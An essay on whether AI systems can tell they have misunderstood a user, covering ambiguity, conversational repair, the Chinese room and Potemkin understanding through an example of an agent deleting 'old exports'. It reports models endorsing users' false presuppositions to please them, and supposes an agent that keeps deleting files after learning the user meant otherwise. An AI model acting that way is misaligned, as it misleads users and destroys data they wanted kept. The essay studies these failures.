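# Whether an AI system can know that it has not understood a user, and how acting as if it understood differs from understanding

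## What a user means and the ways a system can miss it

People who give an AI system instructions leave much of what they want unsaid. The system has to fill the gaps, and it can fill them wrongly without anyone noticing. This raises the questions of whether a system can tell that it has not understood a user, and how acting as if it understood a request differs from understanding it.

The systems discussed here are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers, not from hand-written rules) that developers first train to continue text and then train further to serve as an assistant. Slaats (2023), in *ChatGPT, do you get what I'm saying?*, explains to lay readers that the model ranks the words it knows by how predictable they are in the context, adds one to the answer, and repeats. An agent is a language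 model that takes actions through tools, such as editing files or sending mail. A user can read a wrong answer and reject it, but an agent that misreads a command may change something before the user sees anything.

Suppose an employee types "Delete the old exports" to her company's agent. The company's storage holds several years of files exported from its customer database. She could mean the exports older than 90 days (reading A) or the exports made by a tool that has since been retired (reading B). A reading is one possible account of what the user meant. The two sets of files overlap because the retired tool made most of its exports long ago, but they are not the same. If the old tool and its replacement ran side by side for half a year, the agent would delete some files only under reading A and others only under reading B.

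### Words, speaker meaning and intent

"Old" can describe age, as in "an old tree", or something that has been replaced, as in "my old address". Both readings fit the employee's words, so a dictionary cannot settle which one she meant. What she meant on this occasion is her speaker meaning, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes as what a speaker intends to get across.

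In the best-known analysis of speaker meaning, Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, argued that a person means something by an utterance when she intends it to have an effect on an audience, and intends the effect to come about because the audience recognises this intention. Grice's examples show why the second condition is needed. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to form a belief, but the plan works only if the detective does not see the intention, so the handkerchief means nothing in the relevant sense. Similarly, a host who wants a miserly visitor to leave the room can throw a banknote out of the window, and the visitor will run after it whether or not he sees through the trick. If the host points to the door instead, the pointing has a meaning, because it works by getting the visitor to understand what the host wants.

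A typed command, like pointing to the door, works only if the recipient recognizes the intention behind it, which the recipient must infer from evidence. Grice thought this evidence was ordinary. Hearers presume that a speaker intends what people normally convey by the words, and where doubt remains they look for the meaning that fits the speaker's obvious purpose. If a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, for example, hearers can infer that he does not want a bicycle pump. Similarly, if the employee has spent the morning closing accounts on the retired tool, reading B becomes more likely.

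For an assistant, a user's intent is wider than speaker meaning. It is what she wants done, including conditions she did not state but would affirm if asked. Suppose the auditors have asked the company to keep one export from last year. The employee was not thinking of it when she typed her request, and it is a stretch to say that her words meant "except that one", but she would be appalled to lose it. Grice deliberately leaves such things out of his account of meaning. He counts only the effect that the speaker means to achieve through recognition of her intention, not further results that she hopes will follow. Her wish for a smaller storage bill is not part of what she meant, though it may be the whole reason she wrote. An agent can therefore recover the speaker meaning exactly, delete every export older than 90 days, and still fail her intent by deleting the auditors' file.

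Intent is also separate from wording. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) treats intent as the goal underlying a request, which many different prompts can share. The paper counts a model as understanding intent if it responds alike to prompts that share a goal and differently to prompts that do not. This test does not cover a harder case for an agent, in which two employees type the same four words but want different files deleted.

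### Four sources of unclarity

The exports request is ambiguous because its words fit two or more distinct readings. Sometimes a single word is ambiguous, as in "Please tell me about the seal", an example from the catalogue of unclear requests in *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Sometimes the grammar is ambiguous, as in Slaats's example "Rose saw the man with the binoculars", where either Rose or the man could have the binoculars. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, notes that each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a different but potentially complete result. An agent that follows reading A of the exports request finishes the job, deletes only files older than 90 days, and gets no error message.

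An underspecified request has one reading but leaves out details the system needs to succeed. "I need the weather forecast for New York" is clear except that it doesn't specify a day. If the employee had written "Delete all exports older than 90 days", her request would no longer have been ambiguous, but she still wouldn't have specified whether to delete backup copies too. Papers use these terms differently. Luo and colleagues classify the weather request as ambiguous, while *AM-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for agents, reserves "ambiguity" for requests with several reasonable interpretations and calls the omission of a key requirement "missingness".

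*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines underspecification exactly. It treats a problem as a set of variables, some with known values, and a set of rules that connect them. The known values and the rules exclude some combinations of values. The problem is underspecified if the remaining combinations still allow more than one answer. For example, if all one knows about an animal is that it can swim, "penguin" and "dolphin" both remain possible. The degree of underspecification, *k*, is the smallest number of further variables whose values would settle the answer, whatever those values turn out to be.

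This works for puzzles, where someone has listed the variables, but an ordinary request comes with no such list. The employee has not said in which order to delete the files, at what hour, or whether to keep a log, and there is no end to the details left unstated. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) makes the list finite by counting only the specifications that the user cares about; for everything else, any reasonable assumption will do. That seems right, but the system then has to know which details the user cares about, and it may not.

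A request can also contain a false assumption. "Delete the exports the retired tool made last week" is clearly worded, but if the company switched the tool off in March, no such files exist. The agent could report this, or it could guess which files the user meant and delete those. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested how often models challenge such assumptions in questions about health, science and general knowledge. It used roughly 13,000 claims, many of them false, and presented each in queries at five levels of strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting citations. Models that reason in writing before they answer failed to challenge between 26 and 42 percent of the false claims on average, and between 37 and 70 percent at the strongest level. The models, which included GPT-5 Mini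 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that the rates arise because models treat agreement as the outcome the user wants. If so, a model that endorses a false health claim is wrong about the user as well as the claim, because most people who ask for an article on a health claim would want to be told if it is false.

The last source of unclarity is a user who has not yet decided what they want. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe someone who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the draft, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks which unique tone, but the user does not know. She finds that she wants something restrained but revealing only after seeing one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant. A clarifying question (one asked to decide between readings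 before acting) fails here because she has no answer to give yet. Kim and colleagues therefore trained models to offer options and drafts when the user's wishes are still vague. Grice had similarly noticed that a philosopher asked what an obscure passage in his own book meant may be less remembering than deciding how to take the words.

An undecided user differs from one who has firm requirements but cannot list them in advance, though in practice there is no sharp boundary between the two.

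### Not knowing a fact and not knowing what is asked

An agent that has settled on reading A may still not know which exports are older than 90 days. That is doubt about the world, and the agent can remove it by checking the file dates. Doubt between reading A and reading B is intent uncertainty, which means the system's belief is spread over several accounts of what the user wants. File dates do not help with this, but records that are evidence about what the employee wants might, such as a message in which she complains about the retired tool's file format.

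The two kinds of doubt are easy to confuse. The request "Find the price of the Samsung Chromecast" rests on a false assumption, because the Chromecast is a Google product. A model that knew every price would still have to work out which device the user meant. Yet Luo and colleagues list it as a request about something unfamiliar to the model, which suggests a gap in knowledge.

A model can also be good at answering questions but poor at finding out what information it lacks. Huang and colleagues found that models solved logic problems correctly when the researchers supplied all the missing values, but often stopped asking too early when they had to work out what to ask for.

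An agent may also never consider reading B at all. This unawareness is worse than either doubt because it leaves no intent uncertainty for the agent to detect. Slaats ran into a simple case in June 2023, when ChatGPT gave one meaning for the sentence about Rose and, when asked whether there were others, answered that there were none unless further context supplied them. The exchange shows how unawareness looks to an observer, though a single exchange with a 2023 model is no guide to present systems.

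### How people establish that they have understood each other

People often misunderstand each other, and they have ways of dealing with this in conversation. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the process grounding. The speaker and listener try to make sure they both believe the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for their current purposes. They need a more exact understanding when a mistake would matter more. A vague grasp is enough for gossip, but a caller who has just heard a telephone number will often repeat it digit by digit.

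On Clark and Brennan's account, a speaker has not asked a question just by uttering it. In one recorded exchange they analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". Alan presented an utterance, and Barbara accepted it once she believed she had understood. People look for positive evidence of acceptance in acknowledgements such as "uh huh", in steady attention, and above all in the next turn, because a fitting answer shows how the listener took the question. Listeners can also check their understanding by describing the thing in other words, as in "Joe Wright you mean?"

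When communication goes wrong, people repair it. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports 2,053 occasions on which a listener signalled trouble in 48.5 hours of informal conversation across 12 languages, about one every 1.4 minutes. The signals fell into the same three types in every language. A listener can leave the problem unspecified ("Huh?"), point to one part of it ("Who?"), or ask the speaker to confirm a guess ("She had a boy?"). People tend to use the most specific type they can, which takes them more effort but saves the speaker some. For the agent, the most specific repair would be "The ones older than 90 days?"

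All this depends on how well the listener thinks she has understood. Barbara said "have a car?" because she knew she had missed something. A listener who is wrong but confident doesn't start a repair, so the speaker has to catch the error from the listener's next turn. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (Goddard and Gillespie, 2025) gives an example in which one person says she loved Paris, the other remarks that France is beautiful, and the first corrects herself to London. An agent's next turn may be the deletion itself, in which case the employee sees how the agent interpreted her words too late to stop it.

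### What typed text leaves out

Clark and Brennan compared communication media by what they allow. Face to face, two people share surroundings, see and hear each other, receive words as the other produces them, can both signal at once, and keep their turns in order. Typed chat preserves the order of turns and little else on that list. The agent cannot see the employee frowning at the retired tool's folder while she types. But text lets both sides look back over the conversation and lets a writer revise before sending. An agent with access to files and calendars may also have more background than a colleague on the telephone.

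The information lost when a user types instead of speaking can be measured. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to judge single sentences from television and podcasts, using either the sound or the words alone, and estimated from the classifiers' errors how much information each channel carries. The sound carried more than ten times as much information as the text about sarcasm and emotion, and 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence was a question. The surrounding conversation, which the classifiers did not have, would presumably narrow the gap. Hearing a user's tone would rarely help an agent work out which exports to delete, but it might show that "Great, just delete everything then" is not an order.

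Writers do not compensate for the loss because they do not notice it. In the five experiments reported in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), people tended to overestimate how well they communicated by e-mail, apparently because they found it hard to step outside their own perspective.

Text also changes how misunderstandings are repaired. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) points out that chat interfaces enforce strict turn-taking, so repair prompted by the other party is often the only kind available. The system therefore has to prompt repair when it may have misunderstood the user, and language models have done this poorly. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which models produced fewer grounding acts than humans and tended to presume common ground. Users may not compensate for this.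 *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that people are less likely to start a repair when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. Abbaschian holds that a misunderstanding does most harm when neither side notices it. That is likely to happen when the agent presumes common ground and the user does not check.

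Asking a clarifying question doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, such as a deadline for installation. People who had been asked questions felt better understood, spent less time on the answers, and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a fault when it was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The answers did respect the preferences people had just expressed, so they had some reason to feel understood, but they overestimated how much the assistant had understood.

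### Four questions

The question "Does the system understand?" therefore combines several questions about the agent and the exports. One is whether the agent has worked out what the employee wants, including for the auditors' file. Another is whether it can tell when it hasn't, and so notice that the request has a second reading. A third is about conduct, namely whether the agent acts on its doubt, since it could have doubts and delete the files anyway.

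The remaining question is whether the system cares about the user's intent, in the functional sense that its behavior changes when its belief about what the user wants changes. This sense leaves feelings aside. Suppose that halfway through the job the agent finds a note from the employee that makes clear she meant the retired tool's files. An agent that cares in this sense would stop deleting files by date, while one that doesn't might continue even if it represented her wishes just as accurately.

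## Acting as if one understood, and understanding

Suppose the agent deletes exactly the files the employee had in mind, keeps the one the auditors want, and answers her questions about the job as a careful colleague would. Some philosophers think it could still have understood nothing, because understanding depends on how a system produces its responses or on what connects its words to the world. Others think understanding consists of nothing more than the ability to respond correctly in every situation that could arise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as deeply divided over whether a model understands what it reads, even when it can infer that a colleague praised only for being "always on time" may not be highly regarded.

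### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) gave the best-known argument that producing right answers is not enough for understanding. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although this was not stated in the story. Searle's opponents held that a computer running the right program literally understands the story. Searle accepted the more modest view that such programs are useful for studying the mind. On that view, the computer's understanding is "just as-if", in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*.

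Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for which shapes to hand back in response to which. He does not know that the batches are background knowledge, a story, and questions about the story, or that the shapes he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he knows what those stories and questions are about.

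The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out by hand any program that answers questions in Chinese.
2. That person would not understand Chinese as a result.
3. If the person does not understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does either.
4. So running a program, whatever the program, is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's explanation is that a program handles symbols by their shape, which does not determine their meaning. He accepts that a machine can understand, because he regards the brain as one that does. He leaves open whether something made of other materials could have the brain's causal powers, but he denies that a program alone could supply them.

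According to the systems reply, step 3 is wrong because the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and this larger system understands. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. If a critic says that the man now contains a second, Chinese-speaking subsystem, Searle replies that this subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", whereas the English-speaking one knows that the story is about hamburgers.

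This answer is weaker than it looks. Even if the man knows nothing about the hamburger, something inside him might, since a part can have properties that the whole lacks. When Searle says that the subsystem knows only about squiggles, he is describing it from the man's point of view. By hypothesis, it contains whatever is needed to answer any question about the restaurant. Searle has a point when he complains that the systems reply begs the question by insisting that the system must understand, but his own description of the subsystem assumes that it doesn't. The systems reply shows that step 3 needs an argument, but not that the system understands.

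According to the robot reply, the room understands nothing, but the same isn't true of every machine that runs a program. A computer in a robot with a camera and arms would understand, because its symbols would have causal links to the things they stand for. The employee's agent has a few such links, since it reads a real list of files and can delete them. Searle first notes that this reply concedes his main point, because it adds something besides the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are only more shapes. This second argument works only if step 3 also holds for the robot, so it has the same difficulty as the original.

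Another reply to Searle questions what he means by understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that those who reject his account of the link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. The fact that the man has no experience of understanding the Chinese symbols would then prove less than it seems to.

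### A machine that looks everything up

Searle's argument is meant to work for any program. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) makes a narrower argument about a particular program, and it is harder to resist. Block targets the most defensible version he could construct of the view that behaviour is what makes a system intelligent. On this version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block says "capacity" because a paralysed person, or a clever one who plays dumb, can have the capacity without showing it. He writes about intelligence in the sense of having thought or reason, but the argument applies equally to understanding.

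People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block supposes that a large team of programmers lists every one in which the second party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list in a simple machine. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can hold a sensible conversation on any subject, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers.

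Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, but he does not require that processing to resemble ours. Martians who behaved like people but had different psychological mechanisms would still be intelligent, and so could a machine that learned and solved problems for itself. He does rule out some ways of producing the behaviour, including looking up the answer. He compares a machine that does this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own chess ability from them.

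Nobody could build Block's machine. Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand can be arranged in 10<sup>80</sup> ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an hour's conversation contains thousands of words. Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

One can also reject Block's premise that the machine behaves as an intelligent being would. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows it to be unintelligent. The time limit gives this argument some support, because a table built for a one-hour test has nothing to print in the sixty-first minute, while a person can carry on. Block answers, correctly, that there could be a long enough table for a test of any length, but a long enough test would also exhaust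 any given table. Whether this saves the behavioural view depends on whether an ability to converse must be open-ended, which is unclear because people also stop eventually.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on language models, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to evoke, and understanding as working out the intent from the expression. Intents are about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened or a file system.

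Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and linked by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said after similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she makes sense of the reply herself. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and O has no useful answer.

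The argument has three premises: meaning is a relation between language and something else; a model trained only to predict text is given only one side of that relation; and that side does not contain enough information to recover the other. Searle supposes that the system's behaviour is perfect, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on text would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". When they tried the bear example on GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

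Current assistants would give A sensible advice about her sticks, so the argument has been a poor predictor of results on that kind of test. That doesn't mean all its premises are false. Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on more than text, and they accept that program code with tests attached gives a learner partial access to what the code does. Today's assistants have had much training besides text prediction, and many have learned from images or from the results of running code. The second premise is therefore false of them, and their success doesn't settle whether text alone would have been enough.

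Evidence against the third premise comes from a small model trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review experiments in which researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, although it had never seen a board. A record of moves evidently contains enough information to reconstruct the positions. Othello is a tiny, closed world, however, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a match between internal states and an external situation does not show that the model represents that situation. The same internal states would also match anything else with the same structure as the board.

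### Understanding as ability

A long tradition in philosophy holds that to understand something is to be able to do certain things. Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. The pupil may have a flash of insight and exclaim "Now I can go on!", but whether he has understood depends on whether he keeps writing the right numbers, not on the flash. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), treated understanding as part of knowing how. For Ryle, a boy knows how to play chess if he makes legal moves and avoids illegal ones, even if he cannot state the rules, and being able to recite them is not enough. Daniel Dennett argued more recently that comprehension is made up of many competences and is not something added to them.

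This view has much in its favor. People learn the word "understand" by watching what others do, and they stop applying it on the same grounds. A teacher who doubts whether a student has understood sets a new problem. If two systems would respond alike in every possible circumstance, including ones nobody has thought of, then saying that only one of them understands describes no difference that a user, a teacher or the system itself could ever detect. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, concluded that a robot that behaved in the ways essential to a speaker would have as good a claim as a human to know what words mean.

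Someone who takes this view will reject step 2 or step 3 of the Chinese room, depending on where the abilities are. If the man and his rule book together can do everything a Chinese speaker can, the pair understands. Dennett added that Searle's story misleads the imagination because we picture a man shuffling a few slips of paper, when a program able to answer any question about any story would have to be enormously complex and contain a great deal of knowledge about the world. Searle considered the related objection that we know other people's minds only through behaviour. He replied that the issue is what we attribute to people, not how we know it, to which the ability theorist answers that we attribute the ability.

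Block's machine is the harder case for the view that understanding is an ability, because most people feel certain that the machine understands nothing even when they grant it the ability. An ability theorist can insist that no finite table has the full ability, or can accept that the source of the behaviour matters. Accepting this gives up little in practice, because behaviourism as an avowed movement has few advocates left, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and one can still say that understanding is an ability while allowing that a giant lookup table only fakes it. The octopus doesn't challenge this view, since Bender and Koller say that its ignorance would be exposed.

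The dispute matters less for a real agent. Searle and Block stipulate perfect behaviour, but no real agent behaves perfectly. Any defect that could hurt the employee would show in some possible behaviour, so she can accept the ability view for her purposes. But she will see only a small sample of that behaviour, and Block's machine shows that a good sample can come from a system without a general method for producing it. She needs to know what the agent would do with requests it has not yet received.

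### Understanding a language and understanding a speaker

The Chinese room is about whether a system understands a language, whereas the employee usually needs to know whether the agent has understood what she meant by a particular request. The agent must first grasp what her words mean in general, which Bender and Koller call their standing meaning, and then work out what she intends by them. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to know who Napoleon was and also work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat.

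A new employee told to "Delete the old exports" would understand the sentence but have no idea which files to delete. A colleague who knows little English might catch only "delete" and "exports" but still pick the right files, because he has watched the speaker close accounts on a retired tool all morning. So a person can understand the sentence without knowing what the speaker wants done, or the reverse, and there is no reason to expect a machine to be different.

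Someone could therefore accept Searle's conclusion and still want to know whether an agent gets her intentions right. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience. It attributes a good deal of functional understanding to language models, but no human-like understanding. Recovering a user's intent well enough to act on it is a form of functional understanding. The employee can leave open the separate question of whether any inner experience accompanies it.

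Fluency also hides failures to understand a speaker. If the agent replies "Understood, I'll clear out the old exports now", the reply is correct under both readings, so she can't tell from it which one the agent has chosen. The reply works much like O's "Cool idea, great job!"

### Defining a concept and using it

Researchers who test language models have mostly assumed the ability view. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), the field has largely studied understanding through performance on tasks that people believe require it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) asks when such tests are valid.

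Mancoridis and colleagues note that an exam samples very few of the things a student could do with a concept. Exams still work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the error. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant string, such as a proposed definition or example, as valid or invalid, and they call the correct interpretation *f*\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that if an interpretation a human might hold agrees with *f*\* on those questions, it agrees everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of legend, if it agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone but not everywhere else. If models can misunderstand in ways that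 people never do, passing a human exam is weak evidence that they understand.

To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to judge whether examples fit each concept, produce examples under constraints, and edit examples so that they fit or stop fitting. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. The potemkin rate, which is the rate of failure on the other tasks after a correct definition, averaged 0.55 for judging, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains correctly that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completes a poem by pairing "out" with "soft" and, when asked, says that these words do not rhyme. GPT-4o resembles Ryle's boy,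 who can recite the rules but not play, except that it can also recognise its mistake.

In a second test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether its output was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, inconsistency averaged 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In a third, automated test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, which Mancoridis and colleagues regard as a lower bound.

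*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that some of the rates are doubled. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, and the study multiplies the error rate by two so that guessing scores 1. The 0.55 for judging examples means that models got about 28 percent of them wrong, and the 0.62 in the automated test corresponds to 31 percent. The post also halves the rates for producing and editing, but the study describes the scaling of its main results as applying to the judging task. If so, the rates for producing and editing remain at 40 percent.

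The post's more serious complaint is that there is no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so it is doubtful that a correct definition is a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues address two related worries. They tried keystones that also required several correct judgements of examples, and found that this improved performance on further questions only modestly. They also respond to the worry that the tasks might be too hard for people, giving examples of mistakes that a human who knew the concept would not make. These examples are suggestive but do not measure how often people fail, so the claim that these patterns of error are foreign to humans remains unproved. The more limited finding, that a good definition from these models was weak evidence that they could use the concept, does not need a human comparison.

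The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a replication on 2026 models. Even within the study, models trained to reason at length before answering were mostly more self-consistent, though their rates on the automated test were no better. *TempoBench* (2025) found a related gap with a different method. Every leading model it tested got at least 75 percent of steps right when simulating how a system would behave, but the models did worse at identifying what had caused an outcome. Most of their wrong answers about causes included unnecessary conditions.

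### Looking for understanding in the mechanism

If behaviour is only a sample, one can try to examine what produces it. Beckmann and Queloz argue that researchers can now do this with language models, and that the mechanisms they find are unlike Block's table. They distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it unites descriptions of a thing in different languages and wordings under one internal representation that affects what it does. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it links such representations in ways that match the facts and, ideally, keeps them up to date, as the Othello model does with its board. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a procedure that generates them.

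Their clearest example of a procedure is a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at zero after 112, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorised its examples and failed on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers who analysed its internal workings found that it had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it combines the two angles, then scores each candidate answer *c* by summing terms of the form cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) for five values of *k*. Every term peaks when *c* is the right answer, and although some also come close to their peak at wrong answers, their sum is highest at the right one.

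The network thus began as something close to Block's machine and became something else. Block would be right that the difference lay in the processing, but it also showed in behaviour when anyone tried a sum from outside the training set, as the ability view predicts.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, apply the approach to the Potemkin results. In people, the abilities to explain a thing, do it and spot mistakes in it tend to go together, so we treat one as evidence of the others. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a language model runs many mechanisms of uneven quality in parallel, and that different abilities may depend on different mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 while another works out that it ends in 5. Asked how it got 95, the model describes carrying the one, as taught in school,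 which is a correct way to add but not the method it used.

In their interpretation, GPT-4o did know about rhyme, but that knowledge did not control how it wrote the poem. They propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when the case correctly activates internal machinery that is sound for the task, and that machinery controls the output. A wrong answer can mean that the machinery is missing, or that it was not activated, was misapplied, was outweighed by a cruder mechanism, or lacked room to compute. A model's understanding can therefore be deep but have little control over its behaviour.

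This is a better description of the poem than calling the model's understanding an illusion. But it is a proposal about how to use the word "understanding", and neither side of the older dispute has to accept it. Searle would say that this kind of machinery is just more formal structure, and he had already argued that even a perfect simulation of a Chinese speaker's neurons, built out of water pipes, would understand nothing. The proposal does give a more detailed account of failure. An agent may represent that "old" has two senses, and say so when asked, while the part that selects files still goes by date. Experiments would have to show how well probes (programs trained to read a model's internal activity) can detect such a state.

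### Three tests on the exports

The employee, or whoever tests the agent for her, can judge it only by its behaviour. Three kinds of test help distinguish an agent that has understood her from one that merely produces suitable sentences.

The first changes the context and keeps the words. In one version, she has spent the morning closing accounts on the retired tool. In another, she has just had a warning that files older than 90 days are filling the disk. An agent that follows her meaning should lean towards reading B in the first case and reading A in the second. It should not change its choice when the tester alters something irrelevant, such as the folder's name. The tester also has to guard against shortcuts. Queloz and Beckmann describe a model that classified film reviews reliably until researchers swapped the actors' names, which had been influencing its verdicts. An agent could take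 a similar shortcut by picking reading B whenever the retired tool comes up. It would then misread the message "Finance still needs the retired tool's files, but the disk is full", which mentions the tool but points to reading A.

The second test checks the consequences. Suppose the two tools ran side by side until last month. The tester can ask about particular files before anything is deleted.

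| File | Under reading A | Under reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Retired tool, three years old | delete | delete |
| New tool, 120 days old | delete | keep |
| Retired tool, 60 days old | keep | delete |

The tester learns nothing from the first file, which is unfortunately the typical one. The other two show which reading the agent has adopted, or that it has adopted none and answers each question as it comes. The tester should also ask whether anything on the list ought to be kept regardless of age, to check for the auditors' file. Given the Potemkin results, it would be unwise to rely on questions alone, so the tester should also run the job on a copy of the storage and compare what the agent deletes with what it said it would delete.

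The third test adds a misunderstanding. The agent has listed the files it means to delete, and the employee writes "No, the other ones". Almost any assistant can apologise, but one that has understood the correction will also drop the first list entirely, build a new one based on which tool made each file, and restore anything already deleted under the wrong reading. One that has not understood may add the retired tool's files to the original list, or apologise and carry on. The test is harder if the employee does not realise anything is wrong. If she says "Good, that's the last of that awful tool" while the agent is deleting by date, her remark makes sense only under reading B, and the agent should stop and tell her.

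No set of tests like these is conclusive. An agent could have seen very similar ones in training, so the tester needs to vary the files and the wording. But passing all three takes more than a command of English, because the English stays much the same while her intention changes. If the agent fails, the tester can ask it what "old exports" might mean in general, to find out whether the failure concerns the language or the speaker. An agent that lists both readings and then chooses badly has understood the phrase. It may have misunderstood her, or it may have understood her and carried on regardless, which is a different fault.

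The third test raises the question of whether noticing that one has not understood is part of understanding. It is not sufficient for understanding, because the man in Searle's room knows that he does not understand Chinese, although a question put to the room in Chinese would get the answer that it does. Not every act of understanding requires it either. When a colleague says "shut the door" and there is only one door, a listener can understand without considering whether they have misunderstood.

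Understanding a speaker over time is the ability to follow what she means as the evidence changes. Sometimes the evidence leaves two readings equally likely. A listener who then settles on one with full confidence has made a mistake about her, even if the guess is right, because nothing she said or did supported that confidence. Understanding her therefore includes being able to recognize that her meaning is still open. An agent that lacks this ability may understand many of her requests, but if it deletes the right files after an ambiguous request, it chose them by luck.

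## What it takes to know that one does not know

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* is an encyclopedia entry on AI systems that follow orders of limited scope. It counts the chance to ask the user questions among the benefits of building such systems, but only if the ambiguous situation is "successfully identified as ambiguous". That condition is hard to meet, because an agent can fail to know something without representing that it doesn't know.

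### Being uncertain and knowing it

Suppose the employee's agent is told "Delete the old exports" and assigns a probability of 0.8 to reading A (files older than 90 days) and 0.2 to reading B (files made by the retired tool). The agent is uncertain, and if it received the request ten times, it might delete by age eight times and by tool twice. But it need not have any belief about its own uncertainty. A person can likewise spell "judgement" with an *e* on Monday and without one on Tuesday and never notice that she is unsure of the spelling.

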